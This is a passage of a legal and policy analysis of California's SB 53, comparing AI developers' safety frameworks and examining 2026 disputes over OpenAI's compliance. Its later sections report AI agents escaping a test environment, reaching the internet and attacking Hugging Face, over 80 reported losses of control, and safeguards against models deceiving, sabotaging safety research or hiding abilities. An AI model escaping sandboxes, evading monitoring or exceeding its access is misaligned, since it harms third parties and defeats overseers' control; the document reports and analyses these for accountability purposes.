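Investor lawsuits involve far more money than the AI laws' fines. Furchtgott and Partnoy cite 103 securities class-action settlements in 2009, with a mean of $37 million. Private lawyers bring these cases because they can take a share of the proceeds. Only a state attorney general can seek the AI laws' fines, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation. So the new clauses should have a smaller effect than securities law, whether they encourage or discourage disclosure. Claims under older consumer laws could narrow the gap, but those laws already applied to many of the same statements before 2026.

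A fall in the share price also alerts investors that something may have been wrong with the company's earlier statements, and lawyers can use it to calculate the losses. But if a developer overstates how thoroughly it tested a model and nothing goes wrong, people outside the company may not notice.

Even a badly wrong estimate of catastrophic risk could go undetected for years. Suppose a developer states that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. There is still about a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens in ten years. An earnings forecast, by contrast, can be compared with actual earnings within months. Companies have more reason to be careful, but also to be vague, when they expect someone to check their claims soon.

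The AI laws are stricter than securities fraud law in that they also cover careless errors. Developers may therefore worry about honest mistakes that would not lead to a successful fraud suit by investors, although the good-faith exception reduces that worry.

Securities researchers compared hundreds or thousands of companies, including some that a new law did not affect. There are only a few large frontier developers, and California's law applies to nearly all the American ones. If their disclosures change, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the law, a new kind of model or one executive's decision.

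Some AI developers are also subject to securities law. Shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, could sue if a false safety claim had inflated the share price. The research on investor lawsuits therefore applies to companies like Alphabet directly, not just by analogy. But these companies could already be sued this way before SB 53, so the research cannot show how much a further $1 million fine would change what they publish.

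## How developers' published frameworks changed

Frontier AI frameworks are older than the laws that now require them. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Readers can therefore compare several companies' frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect.

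This section compares every company's framework on the same four topics: danger thresholds, testing before release, outside evaluators and internal use. On each topic, a text is specific if it gives a measurable trigger, the test that would detect it, a deadline, and what the company must then do. "We will respond appropriately to elevated risk" gives none of these, while "If a model scores above 60 per cent on our virology test, we will delay its release until outsiders have tested it for 30 days" gives all four.

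### OpenAI's two frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. On 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

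| Topic | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage |
| Top threshold for self-improvement or loss of control | Includes a measure of speed: a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A model "superior to the most expert humans" in most complex projects, which can evade human control undetected |
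| Testing before release | Tests for each main danger, with no published pass marks | "a suite of scalable evaluations", with no published pass marks |
| Outside evaluators | Used if OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing and outsiders are available | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Internal use | Covers important in-house agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
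| Consequence at the top level | Halt development until suitable safeguards exist | No release while the risk is unacceptable |

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks hardly changed. In both documents, a model reaches the middle level for biological weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither document specifies how much assistance is meaningful.

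The newer document describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" and mentions test results that OpenAI has "pre-determined" as signs of danger. It doesn't give those results or name the tests, so the public cannot check whether a model reached a threshold, though the attorney general could ask OpenAI for the figures. If OpenAI had never set any such figures, its claim to have done so would be false.

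OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is less specific about self-improvement than its Preparedness Framework. It omits both the express rule about halting development and the measure of speed, which is the closest thing to a number in the older framework's thresholds. But it adds a three-tier scale for loss of control, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory. The Preparedness Framework does not treat loss of control as a separate category, a gap that the watchdog group the Midas Project has raised in its dispute with OpenAI (Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*).

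The newer document sets firm deadlines. OpenAI must publish material changes within 30 days, review the framework at least once a year, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. These deadlines all concern documents, and none specifies how long a test must last or when it must be finished.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from 2023. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises version 2, from October 2024, in which dangerous capabilities trigger higher "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. That version also required Anthropic to reassess a model fully after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of further improvements.

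Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) classed the danger thresholds as primarily qualitative in November 2025. A model crossed one, for instance, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026. The fullest published comparison of the framework with other companies' is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index assessed version 3.2, from April 2026, which requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. Each report must explain how Anthropic decided, given the risks, whether to continue developing its models, and the framework provides for outside review of the reports.

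Anthropic's policy is now more specific about reporting, but its commitment to pausing is weaker. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version only commits it to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

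On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). The plan was a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. By March 2026 it covered four kinds of risk, with two danger tiers for each. The tiers are descriptive. For cyberattacks, for example, one tier is "meaningful assistance" and the other is a fully autonomous attack. Each tier requires Anthropic to make a particular safety argument.

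Anthropic's compliance framework is weakest on the risks of internal use, which SB 53 requires it to address. It mainly covers released models. Some internal uses "may also be subject to these processes", while others fall under separate processes that are "in development". The framework doesn't specify which uses belong in which group or when Anthropic will finish the separate processes.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

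Google's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, distinguishes capabilities that could lead to severe harm from those that could lead to significant but lesser harm. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the severe level to warn Google before a model reaches it. Although this structure is more detailed, the Future of Life Institute still advised Google to make its thresholds measurable and found that Google had in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions.

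Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework of July 2025 with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. Under the 2025 text, Meta would not release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe. The 2026 test is whether releasing the model "could substantially contribute" to one. Neither phrase has a numerical threshold, so it is hard to tell which is stricter.

Meta is more specific about the threats it describes. One scenario in its 2025 framework was an automated attack on a large company's network that had up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication, which is enough detail that an evaluator could build a test from it. The 2026 text adds loss-of-control scenarios and lists internal deployment among the kinds of release that Meta plans for.

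xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has the clearest figures of any of these texts. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting these thresholds to decisions about release, so a model could fail without any stated consequence. The MASK limit is also lenient. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass.

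In June 2026 the institute still assessed xAI's August 2025 text, so its index doesn't compare versions of xAI's framework. Microsoft's framework has only a 2025 baseline grading, which rated it stronger on reducing risks than on identifying them.

Across the four companies with texts from both periods, the changes depend on which part of the yardstick is applied.

| Part of the yardstick | Change from the earlier texts to the later ones |
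|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Mostly absent in both periods. OpenAI's document for SB 53 leaves out the one measure of speed in its older framework |
| Named test | Little improvement. The texts describe kinds of test but seldom give the score that matters |
| Deadline | More specific at OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly for reports and revisions |
| Consequence | Less firm at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, especially on pausing |

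### What independent graders found

The most detailed grading of developers' frameworks covers versions written before SB 53 took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they published a score, the passage they relied on and their reasoning. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

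The median score was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve companies would have scored 51 per cent. This weakens the excuse that more specific wording is impossible, although it does not prove that any one company could adopt all of those passages at once. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The best passages on governance would have scored 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20.

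Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. They did not adjust their scores for this because they think frameworks exist to create that kind of accountability. Their method measures whether a commitment is present, not its quality, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set far too high.

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts review evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, and the institute averaged the grades. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

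A third project, AI Lab Watch (2025), scored companies' safety practices as a whole in July 2025.

| Company | Framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | All safety practices, July 2025 (AI Lab Watch) | Framework, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall score out of 4.3, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C+ | 2.28 |
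| Meta | 21% | 5% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D | 0.65 |

Differences across a row do not show whether a company improved, because the graders measured different things. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta much higher than AI Lab Watch did because they looked only at what Meta's framework promised.

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies with broadly the same method since before SB 53 took effect. Between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not improve. The summer edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so these small changes in grades may have little to do with frameworks.

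Neither set of framework grades includes a separate grade for system cards. The closest is the institute's grade for risk assessment, which relies heavily on what companies publish about their tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The reviewers found that no company had run trials measuring how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous, and that almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed.

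Neither grading relied much on the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for SB 53. Stelling and colleagues chose the RSP from Anthropic's two documents because it was more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute described both of Anthropic's documents, but its grading sheet for OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework rather than the Frontier Governance Framework, which had come out six days before the cut-off. The two leading companies' grades therefore depend partly on commitments in documents that they do not present as their legal frameworks.

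### One document for the law, another for the company's own policy

OpenAI and Anthropic both explicitly state the status of their documents. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI identifies the document as its frontier AI framework under California's law. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which includes practices beyond what the law requires.

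Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that it would use its compliance framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The RSP would reflect what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

| | Document for the law | Company's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
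| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |

One innocent reason for keeping two documents is that the laws and the companies' own policies define danger differently. SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, while Anthropic's RSP is about the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence. A single document would need two meanings of "catastrophic risk", and a company would have to revise it whenever a legislature changed a definition. The legal documents are also broader in some respects. OpenAI's covers much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does, and Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP sets no threshold.

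The defensive explanation is that a company, like Larkfield in the earlier example, puts its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that SB 53 does not require it to follow.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI's measure of speed and its explicit rule about halting development appear only in the older document. About two months after labelling the RSP voluntary, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. If that commitment had been part of its legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for dropping it.

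But the texts do not show that either company created its second document to avoid being held to the first. OpenAI copied its weapons and cyber thresholds into the legal document almost word for word, which a company trying mainly to escape liability probably would not have done. Anthropic did not need a second document to weaken its commitments, since it could have revised a legal framework too. The texts are consistent with lawyers being cautious about a few awkward commitments.

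A court may also reject the separation. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the newer one refers readers to the older one for details of how it decides to release a model. The attorney general could quote both passages to argue that at least part of the Preparedness Framework belongs to the legal framework. OpenAI would answer that it has clearly designated one document for that purpose.

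### Which changes came from the law?

Some changes can be traced to a particular rule because they share its wording or cover something that no other rule does.

| Change | Most likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks cover incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 | The figures come from its definition of catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI must publish changes within 30 days and review its framework yearly | SB 53 | The act sets both deadlines |
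| Anthropic and OpenAI cover harmful manipulation | EU code | The code requires it, but SB 53's definition does not mention it |
| OpenAI considers updating its model reports every six months | EU code | The commitment appears among OpenAI's duties under EU law |
| Pausing depends on competitors | Competition | The new conditions refer to competitors |
| Frameworks say more about loss of control | Several | Both sets of rules cover it, and models had become more capable of it |

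Manipulation is the most useful of these categories for separating the EU's influence from California's. Google added it to its framework in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's summary of its December 2025 compliance framework did not include manipulation, but the March 2026 version did. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, revised its framework in April 2026 without adding manipulation as a main category.

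CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, gives another reason not to expect large changes from SB 53. The more demanding state proposals failed, and the ones that passed mirrored existing industry practice. A law that requires companies to continue what they already do may stop them from getting worse, but comparing documents from before and after the law can't show this, because they don't show what companies would have done without it.

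Companies were also loosening their commitments before the law applied. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had changed an early promise about its fourth safety level. By April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final August 2025 version. SB 53 was still a bill then, so anticipation of it could have influenced xAI, but there is no evidence that it did.

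Developers' security plans were also conditional. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critique of several developers' policies, predicted that companies would abandon their plans for stronger protection because it is expensive. It also pointed out that the policies allow this.

The effect of the false-statement clause is even harder to separate from that of the rest of SB 53. The 50-death figure and the 30-day deadline come from other provisions, so a law without a rule against false statements could have produced both.

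Comparing a company's legally required framework with its voluntary one can help separate the effect of the false-statement clause from that of the duty to comply. The clause covers false claims about either document, while the duty covers only the required one. If companies mainly feared the clause, both documents should have become more guarded. If they worried more about breaking their promises, the required framework should be the more guarded of the two.

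OpenAI fits the second pattern. It still relied on the 2025 Preparedness Framework when it published the Frontier Governance Framework, and the commitments it left out of the new document were promises and thresholds for the future, not claims about past work. Anthropic's case is less clear because its voluntary policy also became looser, though competition explains that better than fear of a lawsuit does. Evidence from only two companies is weak, but it suggests that the duty to comply has the stronger influence on how frameworks are worded.

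The clause may have had more effect on system cards, blog posts and interviews, which contain many more claims than the frameworks do about what a company has already done. Nobody appears to have measured whether these became more or less specific after January 2026. A study would have to account for differences between models, because a system card for a more dangerous model is likely to be longer and more cautious whatever the law requires.

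Published texts also cannot show how a company behaves. A developer may test its models thoroughly despite having vague documents, or fail to follow exact ones. Outsiders cannot see whether a company's lawyers removed a precise figure from a draft or its engineers insisted on adding one.

New York's law may allow a better test in 2027. If developers add figures and deadlines only for New York, the likely cause will be its requirement for detail, because both states will have the same rule against false statements.

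## The disputes over OpenAI's compliance

In 2026 OpenAI faced three public accusations that its conduct did not match its own safety documents and statements. In February and again in September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking SB 53. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it under older state laws over a cyberattack by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI rejects the Midas Project's accusations and says the lawsuit singles it out.

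### February: the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan reported that the framework requires models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards designed to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

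OpenAI answered that its framework did not require the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the safety report published with the model, it had written that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the passage in the safety report to clarify it.

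The two sides therefore disagree about whether the framework sets one condition or two.

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Midas Project: high cyber risk is enough** | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| **OpenAI: both conditions must be present** | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

If OpenAI did release the model without the safeguards, it complied only if it was right about both the wording and the model.

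The evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy is limited. An OpenAI spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated it in "proxy evaluations" (indirect tests), and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result is a good reason to want more than indirect tests before concluding that GPT-5.3-Codex cannot work alone for long periods, although it does not prove that either model can.

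#### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The good-faith exception does not apply to the duty to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would not excuse a breach. A court would have to decide what the framework meant.

Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, courts resolve any remaining uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it. OpenAI's framework is not a contract, but the reasoning applies at least as well because the company wrote it alone. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice of a rule it had written itself. However, the company knows what the people who wrote it meant, and if drafts from 2025 show that they had both conditions in mind, a court might well accept OpenAI's reading.

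Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The timing matters because SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the revised text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had to do this if the safety report added a second condition to the framework, but not if the report only explained what the framework already meant. Ambiguity in the original sentence makes it easier to present a change as an explanation.

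#### Did OpenAI make a false statement?

Three of OpenAI's statements about the release could fall under the false-statement clause, and some would be much easier for the state to disprove than others.

| Statement | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" | That it was not confident, or that it left out facts that undermined its confidence |
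| The model "completed our full testing and governance process" | That OpenAI skipped a step, which its records should reveal |
| The model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations" | That the indirect tests did show such capabilities |

The third statement is carefully limited, so it would remain true even if the model was highly autonomous, as long as the tests had missed it. Stating that the model cannot work alone for long periods would have been much riskier for OpenAI. The limit also shows readers how weak the evidence is.

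A false statement about whether the model needed these safeguards would probably be material. A model that is good at hacking and might also deceive its developer could contribute to two kinds of catastrophe listed in the law, and a business customer would want to know whether OpenAI had guarded against that. But OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model, so it could argue that anyone who read the report knew why it had left the safeguards out.

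If the state did prove a material falsehood, the good-faith exception would depend on what OpenAI's staff believed in early February. The US Supreme Court considered a similar issue in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), in which pharmacies were accused of overcharging government health programmes. The pharmacies relied on an ambiguity in the phrase "usual and customary" price. The court held that their own beliefs when they submitted their claims mattered, not what a reasonable company might have believed. The case concerned a ban on knowing falsehoods, so it is relevant to the honesty condition but not to whether the statement was reasonable.

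OpenAI published its reading before the Midas Project accused it, which is one good piece of evidence that it was honest. Internal messages could strengthen or destroy its defence. If staff had planned for months assuming that high cyber risk alone would trigger the safeguards, and adopted the second condition only as the release date approached, the reading would look like an excuse.

The dispute remains unresolved. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The ambiguous wording has helped OpenAI so far, at least in public, by shifting the argument from whether it broke a promise to how the grammar should be read. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework specified a level of danger and committed OpenAI to safeguards at that level. If the framework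 had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the group would have had nothing to compare with the safety report.

### September: the missing risk levels

In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its framework under California's law. According to Capital, a Romanian business outlet relaying a report in Fortune, the framework calls for OpenAI to rate each new model's risk from one to three in each of four categories. OpenAI has promised to apply safeguards that depend on these ratings.

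The Midas Project said OpenAI had not published these levels for any major model it had released since. It cited the June preview of GPT-5.6, the July release of GPT-5.6 and the September release of GPT-6 Astra. If each release needed its own ratings in all four categories, twelve ratings were missing. The group also said the models' system cards had no sections on those categories.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it invests heavily in assessing new risks and publishes the results in its system cards and safety frameworks. It had rated these models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and placed Astra at Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit its legal duties.

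#### Can the older ratings stand in for the new ones?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the cyberattack and biological weapons categories, because its two documents use almost the same thresholds for them. A reader who knows a model's rating under one document can make a good guess at its rating under the other. The case is much weaker for the other categories.

| Category in the Frontier Governance Framework | Does SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk cover it? | Is there an equivalent rating in the Preparedness Framework? |
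|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if no human meaningfully oversees the attack | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | For chemical and biological weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Not as a category of its own | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, if a model evades its developer or user | No separate rating |

Loss of control is therefore the strongest part of the accusation. Astra's documentation discusses whether people can control and direct the model, and describes a system that monitors for misbehaviour in real time. But the Midas Project said the documentation gives no risk level, so outsiders cannot tell whether these are the safeguards the framework requires. Brittney Gallagher, the group's vice-president, said the omission was especially worrying because it involved loss of control.

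The gap also makes the February dispute harder to resolve for newer models. If the loss-of-control level now determines the safeguards against that risk, nobody outside the company can check those safeguards without knowing the level.

#### Failing to rate and failing to publish

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on why the levels were missing.

If OpenAI never assigned these ratings, it probably broke its framework, which requires one for each new model. It could argue that the older ratings served the same purpose, but it would struggle to make that argument for loss of control.

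If OpenAI assigned the levels but did not publish them, the breach is less clear, because a duty to assign levels does not necessarily include a duty to publish them. OpenAI's framework places the levels in a chapter on "systemic risk", a term from EU law, and has a separate chapter on reporting. OpenAI may have recorded the levels in the confidential reports that the EU's code of practice requires developers to send to officials.

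That would answer the accusation that OpenAI broke its framework, but SB 53 separately requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise its risk assessments and their results. A risk level looks very much like a result. OpenAI could reply that a summary may express the result in words or with the Preparedness Framework's levels. A court might accept this for cyberattacks, but for loss of control, the account of the monitoring system describes a safeguard without stating how large OpenAI thought the danger was.

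OpenAI's announcement of the Frontier Governance Framework can support either side. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, which fits its later defence. But it also described the Frontier Governance Framework as a "public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations". A company that publishes a document to meet its legal duties will find it hard to argue that regulators should look at a different one.

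#### The compliance claim

OpenAI's claim that it complies with the law is easier to challenge in this dispute than it was in February. If OpenAI never rated Astra for loss of control, and its framework required it to, a statement that it had followed the framework would be false. The false-statement clause would then apply to both the claim and the missing rating.

The claim would probably be material, at least to officials and specialists, because the missing rating determines the safeguards. The good-faith exception would depend on whether OpenAI considered the question before release and decided that its older ratings were enough. A memo from June explaining how each old level corresponded to a new one would be useful evidence. If the staff who prepared the system cards just kept using the previous template, the claim might be honest but hard to call reasonable, since checking the cards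 against the framework's four categories would take very little time.

The state could establish the basic fact with one request for each model's loss-of-control level and the date OpenAI assigned it. The reply that Capital reported did not give those levels. In this dispute, OpenAI benefits more from having two documents that use different scales than from an unclear sentence.

### The investigation of the July attack

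In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July, according to the Associated Press.

The attack did not trigger any disclosure rule, including SB 53's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. The law's false-statement clause already covers a developer's statements about any of its frontier models, whether or not it has released them.

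Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter that relayed a Politico report. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with Bonta in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, so OpenAI has commitments to California that do not depend on SB 53.

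In October the California Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. His press release announcing the subpoena named two new laws on children's chatbots and toys that his office was ready to enforce, but not SB 53.

In its later complaint, the state accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, a subpoena gives the state much less access to a developer's records than one might expect, at least until a court enforces it. That makes the state less likely to prove a false statement before a case begins.

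### What California's lawsuit claims

On 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has yet to name. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

The state's first claim is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading customers and the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. It says OpenAI misled them by repeatedly assuring the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, which are computer environments cut off from other systems. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

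The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state could win this claim without a court deciding whether any of OpenAI's safety statements were false.

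OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). International Business Times UK cautioned that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

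OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, and Anthropic and Meta have said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Those incidents help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim than against the claim about misleading statements, because they don't show that OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

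OpenAI disclosed the attack, so there is no doubt that it happened. The state still has to prove that OpenAI misled people and that its testing was unlawful. No court had ruled on either claim when the press reported the filing.

#### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53's provisions in the Business and Professions Code. It also does not cite the Labor Code, which contains the act's whistleblower protections, although the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up. The state seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

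SB 53 could still serve indirectly as the basis for a claim of an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but there is no public sign that California is using it this way. The complaint's introduction mentions OpenAI's "internal policies" but doesn't call them a frontier AI framework or name SB 53. The Los Angeles Times described the Unfair Competition Law as prohibiting "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, and International Business Times UK mentioned unlawful practices only in explaining what the statute covers. Neither outlet named SB 53 as a basis for the case or explained why California relied on older law.

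OpenAI could use the good-faith exception if California argued that a false safety statement was unlawful because it violated SB 53, but probably not if the state argued that the statement was fraudulent under the older law. A ruling on fraud could help other courts decide when a claim about AI safety is "misleading", but not what the exception means.

### How SB 53 would apply to the same allegations

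#### Statements about sandboxes and monitoring

A claim that OpenAI tests models in secure sandboxes could be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, because one purpose of a sandbox is to stop a powerful model from escaping control. The attack on Hugging Face did not have to reach 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, since the clause concerns the subject of the statement and not the size of a later accident. OpenAI could answer that it was describing ordinary computer security. The state would then have to connect the statement to the much larger disasters in the definition of catastrophic risk, which the Unfair Competition Law does not require.

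Whether OpenAI made a false statement depends heavily on its exact words. The complaint says OpenAI assured the public that it conducted its tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", but that is the state's description, not a quotation from OpenAI. A gap of several days in the logs would disprove a claim that OpenAI monitored agents constantly, while a court could treat a claim that it took monitoring seriously as puffery. A claim of "robust monitoring" falls between the two and would be harder to defend if dozens of incidents went unnoticed.

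Some of the statements might also be half-truths. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. This can be reasonable, since testers may need to see what a model can do without restrictions. But a customer who reads about a model's safeguards may assume that they also protect the public during testing. If OpenAI's description of its safeguards encouraged this assumption, it could mislead even if it was accurate about the released model.

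Materiality would be one of the easier points for the state to prove. OpenAI's monitoring was meant to catch agents that escaped, so a false claim about it would matter to officials deciding whether to step in and to companies whose systems the agents might reach.

#### Signs that OpenAI "ignored or missed"

The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported this allegation alongside the company's assurances of strict control.

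Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could decide what sort of case the state has under SB 53's two-part test, though it may not matter much under the Unfair Competition Law. The people responsible for OpenAI's assurances were not honest if they knew about the signs and repeated the assurances anyway. If they missed the signs, they may have been honest, and the case would depend on whether they had checked enough to justify the assurances.

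On the second point, OpenAI has made a damaging admission. NPR reported that after the attack, the company acknowledged it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers had raised this before OpenAI assured the public about its monitoring, the assurance would be very hard to defend as reasonable. If they reached that view only afterwards, the admission would show that OpenAI had learned from the attack, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the company should have known when it gave the assurance.

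#### Breach of the framework

A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would depend on the vaguest part of the document. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that the July tests were one of those cases, and then identify a specific promise that OpenAI failed to keep.

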